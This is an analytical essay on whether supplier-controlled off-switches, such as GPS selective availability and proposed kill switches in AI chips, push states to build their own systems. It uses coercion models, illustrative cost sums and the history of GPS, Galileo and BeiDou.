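# Do foreign-controlled off-switches drive states to build their own AI hardware?

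## The question and how it can be tested

An off-switch is any means by which a supplier, or the supplier's government, can stop or degrade equipment or a service that another state already uses. The best-known example was in the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American satellites that tell a receiver anywhere on Earth where it is. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately added an error to the civilian GPS signal, a practice called selective availability, while its own forces could remove the error. Russia, China, India and the European Union have all launched navigation satellites of their own. A common argument in technology policy depends on whether the American switch drove them to do so.

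The argument is that a supplier with an off-switch can change a buyer's conduct by threatening to cut the buyer off. To escape this leverage, the buyer turns to indigenous substitution, which means replacing the foreign system with one it builds and controls itself. Once the replacement works, the threat no longer does. The idea is older than the debate about AI. *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995) warned that the United States would encourage foreign alternatives to GPS if it became an unreliable steward of the system. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies the lesson to AI. Using the order of events as evidence, it argues that "the mere possibility of denial was enough" to make Europe fund its Galileo system, Russia revive GLONASS and China build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

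The argument holds only if the switch causes the home-built programme and the programme succeeds well enough to free the buyer. People who make the argument tend to concentrate on the cause and take the success for granted. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, is more careful, saying that American power over foreign-held chips would "naturally dissipate" if China succeeded in building its own, but treating that success as an open possibility. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves conclude that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on a path to independent capability at the frontier of AI.

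American companies design most AI chips, the processors used to train and run large models, and Kellerman puts Nvidia's share of the design market alone at between 70 and 95 per cent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes chips that report their location and need periodic authorisation from the provider, while *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip. Congress is considering a milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which would make sellers verify where exported chips are. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has said that it will require certain overseas cloud providers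 to verify the location of its chips, as IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on 1 December. If the argument from GPS is right, a switch in these chips would give Washington control over foreign AI computing for some years, after which the United States would lose both the control and the customers. If the argument is wrong, one of the main objections to such switches is much weaker. Some of those who raise that objection have a stake in it, including Nvidia, which sells the chips and wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology".

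### Off-switches and sales bans

A sales ban stops the supply of new equipment but leaves the equipment a state already uses working as before. When the United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, the chips that Chinese firms had already bought kept running. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek built competitive language models partly on chips from before the ban, along with smuggled ones.

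On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI developer, that it needed a licence before it could provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses that had built them into their daily work were interrupted mid-task. Foreign users got Fable back on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski use the episode to show that a government can withdraw a running service in days, without warning and without regard to alliances. Chavez (2026) points out in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that the order named no target, so it was closer to a general withdrawal of a product from foreign markets than to a switch thrown against one country. It was still an off-switch, because people lost something they were already using.

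A state can stockpile chips against a sales ban, but a stockpile is no help against an off-switch, which can also disable the chips in storage. An off-switch might therefore give a stronger push towards home production, but that is a guess until someone looks at cases. Evidence about one measure doesn't automatically apply to the other, though critics of chip controls often treat it as if it does. In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra argues that controls built into chips might defeat themselves by giving target countries more reason to grow their own semiconductor industries. Vipra's main example is China's reaction to the American export controls, which are a sales ban.

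Some cases fall between an off-switch and a sales ban. Kellerman reports that the F-35, an American fighter aircraft that many allies fly, contains no kill switch but depends on maintenance, software updates and targeting data that the United States could withhold. Chavez counts cutting off the access or updates that a system needs to keep running as a kill switch. That seems right. Refusing to send updates formally resembles a sales ban, but what matters is whether equipment the buyer already owns stops working or gets worse.

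Location verification, a check that a chip is where its owner says it is, doesn't count as an off-switch so long as nothing happens to a chip that fails the check. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, stresses that the bill forbids kill switches. But buyers may not care about this distinction, and a government can fear a switch that doesn't exist. In July 2025, according to CSIS, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked or disabled remotely, and Nvidia denied that any such feature existed.

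### How GPS fixes a position, and how the United States blurred it

Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts its own position and the exact time. A receiver records when each signal arrives. Because radio travels at the speed of light, the distance to the satellite is that speed multiplied by the travel time, as the official explainer *How GPS Works* sets out. With distances to at least four satellites, the receiver can calculate its position in three dimensions.

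Three satellites would be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock. It has a cheap one, so its clock error is a fourth unknown and it needs a fourth satellite to solve for it. In symbols, for each satellite *i* at a known position,

$$\sqrt{(x-x_i)^2+(y-y_i)^2+(z-z_i)^2}=c\,(t_{2,i}-t_{1,i}-b)$$

where *x*, *y* and *z* give the receiver's position, *c* is the speed of light, the two times are those of arrival and of sending, and *b* is the amount by which the receiver's clock runs ahead. Everything depends on the satellite telling the truth about its position and its time. Light covers 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a satellite clock that is wrong by a third of a microsecond puts the distance out by about 100 metres.

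Selective availability exploited this. The US government described the method in *GPS & Selective Availability Q&A*, which it issued in 2000 when it ended the practice. The satellites shifted their clock signals back and forth, which engineers call dithering, and broadcast slightly false data about their orbits. As a result, 95 per cent of readings had a horizontal error of up to about 100 metres. The error also drifted, so users could not quickly average it out.

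The government altered the signals according to a code, and receivers with the right keys could undo the alteration. American and other authorised users also had an encrypted signal, the P-code. Pace and colleagues put its accuracy at 20 metres or better, when civilian users got 100 metres. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a security module inside military receivers completely removed both the clock error and the orbit error.

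The United States turned selective availability on in March 1990 and suspended it from that September, before the Gulf War, until July 1991. The National Research Council attributed such suspensions to a shortage of the special receivers in the American forces. Selective availability affected civilian receivers worldwide, including those that soldiers carried in wartime.

A more lasting weakness of the deliberate degradation was that nearby receivers had almost the same error. An error in a satellite's clock affects every receiver equally, and false orbit data affect neighbouring receivers almost equally. A ground station that knows its own position precisely can therefore compare it with the position GPS gives and broadcast a correction to receivers nearby. Pace and colleagues reported that this method, called differential correction, cut the civilian error from about 100 metres to between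 5 and 10, or less, and could get round the degradation.

Dithering did make the job harder, because a correction goes stale as the error changes. The National Research Council worked out how long a correction would last without it. An undisturbed satellite clock drifts by about five parts in ten trillion. For the drift to add 0.2 metres of error takes

$$t=\frac{0.2\ \text{m}}{(3\times10^{8}\ \text{m/s})\times(5\times10^{-13})}\approx 1{,}333\ \text{s}$$

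or some 22 minutes. With selective availability on, stations had to send corrections fast enough to keep pace with the dithering, which used up room in the broadcast. They managed it. The Council concluded in 1995 that the spread of differential systems had "significantly undermined" the military value of selective availability and that it would soon be essentially useless against an adversary.

This makes GPS an awkward precedent. By the mid-1990s a foreign government did not need its own satellites to overcome selective availability on its own territory. It could use ground stations, which the National Research Council noted were easy to set up. But the ground networks of the time served only users within range of their transmitters, so they were of little use to an army that wanted to strike far away. They also worked by correcting the GPS signal, so they would be useless if the United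 States jammed or withheld that signal over a region. Washington said in 2000 that it was developing ways to deny the civilian signal region by region. A state may therefore have built its own satellites because of the 100-metre error, which it could measure every day, or because of a complete cut-off, which it only imagined. The claim should be worded to make clear which of these motives it covers.

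### Four tests

Four questions can separate a switch that caused a programme from one that merely happened to exist at the same time.

1. Did the home-built programme begin before anyone had used the switch or feared its use?
2. Did the officials who approved the programme name the switch in the documents of the time?
3. Did the programme's pace or budget rise after an alleged use of the switch, and fall after the supplier removed it?
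4. Did states that faced the same switch act alike?

Dates can weaken the claim more than any other evidence. A later event cannot have caused a programme that was already under way, though it may explain the programme's speed or funding. But the claim uses the word "feared", and fear, unlike the start of selective availability, has no known date. A defender of the claim can always move the fear back to when a state first depended on someone else's satellites. To prevent this, the test should count fear only where someone wrote it down.

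Documents from the time of the decision, such as cabinet papers, budget requests and planning studies, are therefore better evidence than memoirs and anniversary speeches, but they are not proof. When Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission presented its technology sovereignty package in June 2026, she said that one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. Yet Chavez points out that the package may also serve European industrial competitiveness, and a foreign threat is a more persuasive justification for subsidising local firms than their lobbying. The absence of any mention of an off-switch is perhaps stronger evidence against the motive than a mention is for it, at least where the papers are public and citing the switch would have helped to sell the programme.

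The pace and funding of rival programmes offer the best test of the claim, because it predicts that a foreign-controlled switch should add urgency and that removing the switch should take some away. The National Research Council made the second prediction in advance, writing in 1995 that ending selective availability, the deliberate error in the GPS signal, could "potentially forestall the development of rival satellite navigation systems". A programme that carried on regardless would count only moderately against the claim, because governments rarely cancel satellites they have half paid for, and the United States kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis after it gave up the deliberate error.

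Selective availability blurred the signal for civilian users everywhere alike, which makes it easier to compare states. If some of the states that relied on the blurred signal built satellites and most did not, then the switch alone was not enough, and something else must explain the difference, such as wealth, an arms industry or a likely war with an American ally. The switch threatened some states more than others, which complicates the comparison. Belgium, for example, had less reason than China to expect the United States to use it.

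A claim that passed all four tests would still not be proven. Only a handful of governments have built navigation satellites, which is too few for statistical analysis, and they watched one another, so they are not really independent cases. States that considered building a system and dropped the idea have left less evidence than those that went ahead. Officials made many of their statements about motives years later, when the satellites were up and foreign betrayal made a better story than contracts and prestige. Motives also overlap, so a military that wants accurate missiles, a ministry that wants an aerospace industry and a leader who distrusts Washington may all sign the same document.

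Motives overlap even more with AI chips, because China has been under a sales ban since 2022. CSIS notes that Beijing has already used the export controls to justify large investments in Chinese chipmakers such as Biren and Moore Threads. If the United States now put an off-switch into its chips, it would add one more motive to a programme that already had several, and nobody could tell from the programme's size how much the switch had contributed.

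## What theory predicts a dependent state will do

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) gave the idea of trade as a weapon its modern form. Its central concept is the influence effect. As the economic historian Barry Eichengreen summarises it, a dominant state can structure its trade so that disruptions hurt its partners more than itself. Hirschman's remedy for the weaker side was to spread its trade among several partners. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) quotes Hirschman's description of this as "an elementary defensive principle" for small trading countries. The original advice was therefore to find other suppliers, not necessarily to produce the goods at home.

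Hirschman later thought the book had stopped too early. In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), he argued that a small country dependent on a large one pays close attention to the relationship, while the large one has many other concerns. The small country may therefore work harder to escape than the large one works to hold on. This is an early version of the claim about off-switches, but it covers only the will to escape, not whether the country has the engineers to do so.

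Hirschman thought mostly about pairs of countries. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Farrell and Newman looked at networks, which tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than the other nodes. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Location verification for AI chips would give Washington something like a panopticon, and an off-switch would give it a chokepoint.

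A state with authority over a hub can use it against other countries only if domestic institutions let it give orders to the companies running the hub. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could both monitor and cut off banks through SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between them. American agencies could collect information over the internet but had no institutions for cutting another country out of it. The United States has such institutions for AI, since one letter from the Commerce Department stopped foreign use of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

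Scholars disagree about how long such power lasts. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected imbalances to shrink as other countries filled the gaps in the network. Farrell and Newman criticise them and think that networks keep producing lopsided power. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) suggests how both could be right: a cut-off hurts at once, because nobody can approve new suppliers quickly, but over the years it encourages stockpiling, substitution and parallel industries. It adds that controlling one bottleneck does not end dependence elsewhere, so a state that learns to design chips may still need foreign machines to make them.

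States can also evade controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) reports that CoCom, the arrangement through which Western governments limited technology exports to the Soviet bloc, did not stop the Soviet Union from getting key technologies, and expects China to be better at evading controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists smuggling, algorithms that need less computing, and home-made chips as likely responses to controls. A working off-switch would make smuggling much less useful, because the switch could disable smuggled chips too. That is another reason to think a switch pushes states harder towards home production than a sales ban does.

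### Threats, insurance and restraint

Clayton and colleagues turned these arguments into a formal model in which events happen in a fixed order. Their main example is financial services, where the United States runs the dominant system and every other country has a smaller one.

1. Every government sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own firms, which it cannot change later.
2. The dominant state, which the model calls the hegemon, makes each foreign firm an offer: accept certain demands, or lose access to the dominant system.
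3. Firms accept or refuse, and then production takes place.

A firm accepts if it does at least as well by complying as it would without access. With Π for profit and *D* for the cost of the demands, the condition is

$$\Pi_{\text{with access}}-D\;\ge\;\Pi_{\text{without access}}$$

The hegemon raises its demand, *D*, until the two sides are equal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank earns 100 with the American system and 60 without it. Washington can demand the whole gain of 40, in money or in compliance with its policies, which leaves the bank with 60.

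The bank's government anticipates that its firms will end up with only what they could earn without the American system, so it tries to raise that amount by subsidising the home system and discouraging use of the American one. Suppose the bank can now earn 70 with the home system alone, but only 80 with access to both, because it uses the better American system less. Washington can then demand at most 10. The policy reduces total value by 20 but lets the bank keep 10 more, so the country is better off.

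In the model by Clayton and colleagues, a dependent state has to insure itself before the threat arrives, because a country cannot build a financial system in the months after losing access to one. The model also assumes economies of scale, meaning that a system works better the more firms use it, so every transaction through the American system leaves the home system a little weaker. In the simplest version, this effect is so strong that each government bans the foreign system completely. In the general version, governments only tend in that direction. Where there are no scale effects or price effects, the government's best policy is to do nothing, since it cannot improve on what its firms could earn without intervention.

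Navigation may be a poor guide to chips because a home chip industry needs customers. A navigation satellite costs the same to run whether ten people or ten million use its signal, and multi-constellation receivers use several states' satellites at once, so people can use GPS without giving up the local system. A chip factory needs volume, and so does the software written for its chips, so each American processor that a Chinese firm buys is a lost sale for a Chinese chipmaker. If the model is right, governments that want independence will restrict foreign chips, though they had little need to restrict GPS.

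This also means the hegemon can gain by limiting its own demands. If Washington credibly promised to take no more than 15 per cent of the bank's earnings, the government could drop its restrictions. The bank would earn 100 again and keep 85, and Washington would get 15 instead of 10. Clayton and colleagues prove a version of this for their simple model, and they see international organisations partly as a way for a powerful state to limit its own power. For similar reasons, the hegemon may benefit from selling cheaply, since low prices discourage foreign rivals. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) adds that whoever controls a hub will resist its dependents' attempts to diversify, because its leverage depends on their continued reliance on the hub.

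A supplier that can switch off another state's hardware will struggle to convince that state it never will. When the Trump administration scrapped its predecessor's worldwide rule on AI chip exports, the legal powers behind the rule stayed in force, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out. Lawfare describes American controls on chips and models as a "policy roller coaster". A foreign ministry that watched Washington withdraw the June 2026 controls on Anthropic less than three weeks after imposing them would learn that restrictions can start and end quickly. Leaving a switch out of the hardware is more convincing than pledging not to use one. On this theory, building one in puts the supplier at a disadvantage even if nobody ever uses it, because it makes restraint harder to promise.

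How much insurance is enough? The answer depends on how the hegemon's power grows with its share of the market. When the hegemon withdraws, the cost of a target's foreign supplies rises by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\omega}\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

where ω is the share of those supplies that the hegemon controls and σ measures how easily buyers can swap one foreign supplier for another. Clayton and colleagues use σ = 1.78 for finance. At that value, a hegemon with 90 per cent of the supply can raise the cost about 19-fold. With 80 per cent, it can raise the cost about 8-fold. A rival with a tenth of the market can therefore remove much of the threat, and Clayton and colleagues conclude that a country can buy a good deal of security while rearranging little of its trade. They did not estimate the figure for AI chips. Still, the formula suggests that a Chinese supplier with a modest export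 business might weaken American leverage over third countries that never build anything.

In the bargaining model in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026), the threatened government also stops short of complete self-sufficiency. Two governments face a trade crisis, each under political pressure at home from its own shortages and lost sales. The threatened government concedes half the difference between the two pressures. If the pressure on it is 10 and the pressure on the coercer is 4, the concession is worth 3. Reducing its own pressure to 4 would therefore be enough to avoid conceding anything. Public determination not to give in also lowers the pressure, and it costs less than a chip factory. An off-switch shifts this bargain in the supplier's favour, because a sales ban immediately costs the supplier's firms revenue, whereas disabling chips already sold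 can spare them that loss, at least until customers go elsewhere.

### A rough calculation

In the model of Clayton and colleagues, cut-offs never actually happen, because targets give in. Real governments also worry about the cut-off itself, and they want satellites and chip factories for other reasons. A simple sum brings these motives together. It is illustrative, and the amounts are not estimates for any country. A state builds its own system when

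$$p\times L\times T+V>C$$

Here *p* is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, *L* is the loss in a year when it happens, and *T* is the number of years the new system gives protection. *V* is the system's value apart from that protection, for missiles, local industry or prestige, and *C* is its cost. In this example, *L* is $30 billion, *T* is 20 years and *C* is $10 billion.

| Yearly chance of a cut-off (*p*) | Value anyway (*V*) | *p* × *L* × *T* + *V* | Build? |
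|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | $6 billion | No |
| 2% | 0 | $12 billion | Yes |
| 0% | $12 billion | $12 billion | Yes |
| 2% | $12 billion | $24 billion | Yes |

If a state has no other motive to build, it builds once the chance of a shutoff exceeds one in 60 a year. No intelligence service can tell a 1 per cent chance from a 2 per cent chance, so two sensible governments with the same information could decide differently. If the other motives are worth $12 billion, the state builds even if it trusts the supplier completely. Its officials may sincerely fear the switch and often say so, but the state would build even if the switch were removed.

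An off-switch is decisive when a state's other motives for building its own hardware are worth less than the cost and the fear of a cut-off makes up the difference. If the chance of a cut-off is 2 per cent, this is true whenever the value of those other motives, *V*, is below $10 billion, even if it is zero. If the chance is 1 per cent, *V* has to be between $4 billion and $10 billion. *V* will often be above that range for a large military power with an aerospace industry, and it will be below the range for a small state without one. On these numbers, the small state won't build unless it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 1 per cent.

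The sum leaves out several things. If the state discounts future losses by 5 per cent a year, protection at a 2 per cent chance is worth about $7.5 billion, less than the project costs. The project is also not worth its cost if the state thinks it has only an even chance of making the system work. Cheaper protection may exist too, such as the ground stations that could correct the blurred GPS signal. On the other hand, governments often pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, as householders do when they insure against fire.

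A 2 per cent annual chance of losing $30 billion is an expected loss of $600 million a year. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, a state that gives up $600 million a year in contracts or policy to stay on good terms with its supplier has the same reason to build its own hardware, even if the supplier never cuts anyone off. The absence of cut-offs is therefore weak evidence that dependent states have given up little.

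### What a switch adds to a sales ban

A sales ban threatens a state's supply of new AI hardware, while an off-switch also threatens the hardware it already uses. How much this adds to the threat depends on how long the hardware lasts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, puts the typical life of an AI chip at only a few years.

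Suppose, again for illustration, that a country's chips produce $30 billion of value a year, last five years each and need replacing at an even rate. After a sales ban, the chips wear out gradually. The country loses about $3 billion in the first year, then $9 billion, $15 billion, $21 billion and $27 billion, or $75 billion over five years. If an off-switch disables the chips instead, it loses $30 billion every year, or $150 billion over the same period. From the sixth year, the country loses $30 billion a year in either case.

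So the switch's main advantage to the supplier is speed. In a one-year crisis it does ten times the damage of a ban. In the earlier calculation, with a 2 per cent yearly chance of a cut-off, building its own hardware is worth $1.2 billion to a buyer that fears a one-year ban and $12 billion to one that fears a one-year switch-off, so only the switch-off can justify a $10 billion programme. If the buyer fears a five-year cut-off, building is worth about $30 billion under a ban and about $60 billion under a switch-off, so it builds either way. A switch should therefore matter most to states that fear short, sharp pressure and have not seriously expected a long embargo, such as American allies.

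The example assumes that a country's stock of chips stays the same size. Countries are expanding their AI computing, so new supply is a larger part of what they could lose, and the loss from a ban is closer to the loss from a switch. An existing ban also changes the comparison. Chinese firms cannot buy the most advanced American chips, so a new switch would affect only the models that Washington still lets them have, unless a software update could add it to older chips.

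Export bans and off-switches also affect how hard it is for a state to build its own hardware. Ma, Wang and Zhu, in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, model trade, research and the spread of technology across countries together. They find that US export controls slow technical progress in both the United States and China, because China receives less foreign knowledge and American firms do less research. On that account, a ban strengthens the motive to build but makes the work harder. An unused off-switch lets the state keep the foreign equipment and whatever its engineers learn from it.

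But a ban also gives local chipmakers customers who can no longer buy the better product. In *A Model of the Chip War* (Park 2021), less productive firms enter the market after a government uses a chokepoint against a rival's industry, and the sanction fails unless nearly all suppliers, old and new, cooperate. An unused off-switch doesn't give local firms this opening unless their own government closes the market. I don't know of a way to tell from theory alone which effect is larger. Ma and colleagues and Park both model restrictions on supply, and statistical studies of the chip bans have measured some of the effects.

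### Predictions

The theory predicts that a far-sighted state will build its own hardware before anyone cuts it off, because afterwards is too late. A programme that began before any incident is therefore consistent with fear of the switch, provided that officials recorded that fear. An incident should matter because it raises the state's estimate of *p*. If budgets did not change after a supposed cut-off, either the incident changed few minds or other motives had already determined spending.

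Removing a switch should stop programmes that have barely begun but not advanced ones. In the illustrative sum, when the chance halves from 2 to 1 per cent, the state cancels a project that exists only on paper. Once it has spent more than $4 billion of the $10 billion, it continues, because finishing costs less than the remaining $6 billion of protection. If a rival programme was still being planned when the United States gave up selective availability, and it continued at the same pace, that would be evidence against the switch as a motive.

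Small, friendly states have little reason to expect a cut-off, so they should look for a second supplier unless they have another use for a system of their own. If they built one without such a use, the off-switch would seem to have a much stronger effect on their decisions than this reasoning predicts.

Theory also predicts that states building their own systems will stop well short of complete independence wherever a partial alternative reduces the threat sufficiently, and will keep using the foreign system alongside their own. For chips, where foreign purchases weaken the home industry, the model of Clayton and colleagues predicts that governments will actively discourage them. If a government said it feared an American off-switch but still let its firms buy American chips freely, that would be evidence against the model, or evidence that the government had exaggerated its fear.

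## What happened after the United States gave up its GPS switch

Between 1996 and 2007, the United States promised to end selective availability (the deliberate error in GPS signals), ended it, and then decided to buy no more satellites capable of it. Experts had forecast in 1995 how such steps would affect foreign rivals of GPS, so the episode is the closest thing to an experiment in the history of navigation. It is a fairly good one because Europe's Galileo was still only a plan when the error ended.

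### The forecasts of 1995

Congress had asked two bodies for advice on the future of GPS, and they published a joint summary in May 1995. The National Research Council covered the technology, while the National Academy of Public Administration, a society of former officials and scholars that advises governments, covered management and policy.

The National Research Council expected civil users to see the end of selective availability as a gesture of good faith, which might forestall rival systems. It also thought the United States would give up very little by ending it. Differential correction was already removing the error, and Russia planned to complete GLONASS that year with no deliberate error in its civil signal, so an adversary would soon have two ways to get accurate positions.

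The Academy's panel, under the former defense secretary James Schlesinger, wanted the United States to set the deliberate error to zero at once and deactivate the capability after three years. American commanders had already turned the error off to help their own troops in the Gulf War and in Haiti in 1994–95. The panel thought the policy added to foreign doubts and talk of alternatives, but that foreign governments also disliked depending on a system run by the American military. It warned that worries about control and sovereignty could produce a competitor even though the civil signal was free. It therefore recommended giving other countries a voice in the future of GPS and asking them to share the cost.

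Pace and colleagues, working for the White House at the research institute RAND, instead found no compelling reason either to keep selective availability on in peacetime or to turn it off. In the full study behind their policy brief, they recommended keeping it as a wartime option and postponing any decision until Washington had consulted other governments and shown that it could deny GPS to an enemy by other means. They noted that some allies might even prefer the error to stay, because the most accurate signals in their region would then come from correction stations those allies controlled.

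Pace and colleagues thought foreign rivals unlikely as long as the United States went on running GPS as it had, since it is hard to recover the cost of a navigation system while someone else gives the service away. They thought unstable policy, user fees or a failure to replace old satellites could bring rivals in. They cited estimates of $770 million to $1.4 billion for replacing the GPS satellites. One satellite communications venture found that providing its own precise time signal would delay the payback on its investment by about a year, and chose to rely on GPS while keeping the plan in reserve. Pace and colleagues also judged that only Russia, Europe and Japan had the industry to build a full system.

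The National Research Council's forecast implied that ending the deliberate error would discourage rivals, while RAND's implied that reliable, free service would be enough. In the Academy's view, rivals might appear anyway, because neither step changed who controlled the satellites.

### One switch exchanged for another

The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996), which President Clinton approved in March 1996, stated that the United States intended to stop using selective availability within a decade. The president would review its use every year from 2000. The policy also required the Defense Department to develop ways to prevent hostile use of GPS without unduly disrupting civilian use.

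Progress on those countermeasures determined when the error ended. Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, said repeatedly at the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000) on 1 May that the only obstacle had been the need to show that the United States could deny GPS to an adversary. Money had asked the military's joint staff in December 1998 for a plan to end the error. He said the last convincing test of the new capability came shortly before the staff reported in February 2000, and Clinton approved the change at the end of April. The error went to zero on the night of the briefing, six years before the deadline.

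Money declined to explain how the denial worked but described its reach. He said that if American forces denied the signal in the Balkans, users in Berlin, Frankfurt or Athens would have no problem. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, announced both the end of the worldwide error and a proven ability to deny GPS region by region.

Selective availability could only be applied worldwide, so a president who turned it up against one country would also have hurt American airlines, surveyors and farmers. Regional denial, which replaced it, spares most of them and is therefore easier to use, so a country that expected to fight the United States had little reason to feel safer after the change.

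Accounts differ on whether fear of rivals prompted the decision. When a reporter asked about foreign systems, James Baker, who ran the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, replied that they were "not really a driver". Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, a CSIS paper, wrote that the White House acted early partly because of the threat from Galileo, and because it feared that the error gave other nations a reason to build their own systems. Lewis cited no document for this, but Baker had an obvious reason not to credit a European plan with changing American policy. Both accounts may be partly true. Worldwide acceptance of GPS had been a stated aim since 1996, which explains why the United States needed to remove the error, and the successful test explains why it did so in 2000.

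If Lewis is right, Washington removed the switch because a rival was already gathering support. That makes the case a weaker test than it looks of whether removing a switch prevents rivals.

The United States also kept the ability to add error to the civilian signal after it stopped doing so in 2000. Satellites already built by then retained the feature, with the error set to zero, according to the official *GPS & Selective Availability Q&A*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government said that it had not turned the error back on, in a notice still carried on its official page *Selective Availability*. In March 2003, as the Iraq war began, it said that it could prevent hostile use of GPS inside a theatre of operations without affecting civilians elsewhere. The Air Force planned to build selective availability into its next generation of satellites, GPS III.

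An advisory board on satellite navigation first met in March 2007, again with Schlesinger as chair. According to Government Executive's *Pentagon urged not to use ability to degrade GPS signals* (2007), Schlesinger could not conceive of a situation in which selective availability had any credibility. James Miller of NASA told the board that many countries still distrusted GPS because they thought the feature let Washington turn the system off at any time. Selective availability could not do that, though the United States could do so by other means. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ditch Selective Degradation* reported the board's view that putting the feature into GPS III would breed mistrust and add cost and weight.

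On 18 September 2007 the U.S. Department of Defense announced, in *DoD Permanently Discontinues Procurement Of Global Positioning System Selective Availability*, that GPS III would not have Selective Availability. It wanted to remove an uncertainty that had worried civil users worldwide. The Register (2007) pointed out that the United States would still be able to degrade or deny the signal over limited areas, which had always been more likely than degrading it everywhere.

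### What the rivals did

Russia had already put part of GLONASS into orbit by 1995, so the forecasts could only apply to newcomers. The obvious newcomer was Europe. In March 1998 the EU's governments asked the European Commission to explore a joint system with the United States. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the United States refused, for military reasons, to share ownership of GPS or give Europe an effective role in controlling it. The Commission then proposed Galileo, which would work alongside GPS under European control.

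In May 2000 Galileo was in what the Commission called its definition phase, with no satellites and no assured radio frequencies. The day after Clinton's announcement, Goldin (2000), in *Prepared Remarks of NASA Administrator Daniel S. Goldin, GNSS 2000*, gave the news to a conference of European navigation institutes. Goldin described GPS as a free resource for all nations and asked the audience to press their governments to support new GPS frequencies at a world radio conference the following week. SpaceWar reported the Commission's view that the radio conference had also given Galileo enough spectrum to go ahead independently of GPS.

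Later that year the Commission recommended continuing Galileo. It planned to finish development by 2005 and deploy the satellites by 2007 (CORDIS, *Galileo project set to continue*). The EU's Council of Ministers approved the programme in April 2001, and the first experimental satellite was launched in December 2005, according to the European Commission (2007). China launched its first BeiDou satellites in late 2000, and India approved its regional system, now called NavIC, in 2006.

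| Date | American step | Rival programmes |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Experts disagree about ending selective availability | GLONASS partly in orbit |
| March 1996 | Clinton promises to end it within a decade | |
| March 1998 | | EU governments seek a joint system |
| May 2000 | Error set to zero; regional denial ready | Galileo in definition phase |
| Late 2000 | | Commission recommends continuing Galileo; first BeiDou launches |
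| April 2001 | | EU ministers approve Galileo |
| 2006 | | India approves its regional system |
| September 2007 | GPS III to lack the capability | Commission prepares its case for pressing on with Galileo |

No government cancelled a satellite navigation programme after either the 2000 or the 2007 decision. Galileo fell years behind schedule, but mainly because the plan to finance it privately failed.

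### Why they carried on

One explanation is that the concession came too late. That holds for GLONASS and for China's first satellites, which engineers must have been building well before May 2000. It is much less convincing for Galileo, because Europe had spent little on it by then. In the illustrative sum given earlier, a fall in the perceived threat should stop a project that exists only on paper. However, European officials and companies had been working on the idea for two years, and political commitment can form before much money is spent.

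The 100-metre error was probably not what drove Galileo. Clinton promised in 1996 to end it by 2006, and Europe planned to deploy its satellites by 2007. Europeans who believed the promise had no reason to build Galileo to escape the error, since it would end first. Those who doubted the promise lost that reason when the error ended in May 2000. The programme went ahead on schedule after both events.

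An earlier concession might have worked. The two bodies that advised Congress wanted the error turned off in 1995, before the European debate had produced a programme to defend. Washington took five years to do it, so we can't know whether acting sooner would have changed the outcome.

A second explanation is that the concession was only partial. This fits the Commission's complaint late in 2000 that GPS did not guarantee accuracy or continuity of service. Ending selective availability improved accuracy but did not guarantee it, and did nothing about continuity. For the seven years until the GPS III decision, the world also had to rely on an American statement of intent not to use a feature that the Air Force was planning to buy again.

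Regional denial is a plausible motive for Beijing but a weak one for Brussels. In Money's own example of it, Berlin, Frankfurt and Athens kept a working signal, and Lewis put the likelihood that the United States would shut off GPS for Europe at "nil".

Building its own system does not fully protect a state from regional denial either. The Academy's panel had recommended jamming as a substitute for selective availability, and Pace and colleagues wanted the Pentagon to be able to deny GLONASS signals as well as GPS. Washington cannot turn off or blur the service of a state with its own satellites, but American forces can still try to jam that state's receivers on the battlefield. Jamming is harder to use if the state's signals share frequencies with American military ones, because it would then harm both. According to Lewis, some Americans suspected Europe of choosing Galileo's original frequencies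 for that reason. Europe and the United States settled the dispute in 2004, when Europe accepted a signal design that protected the American military signal.

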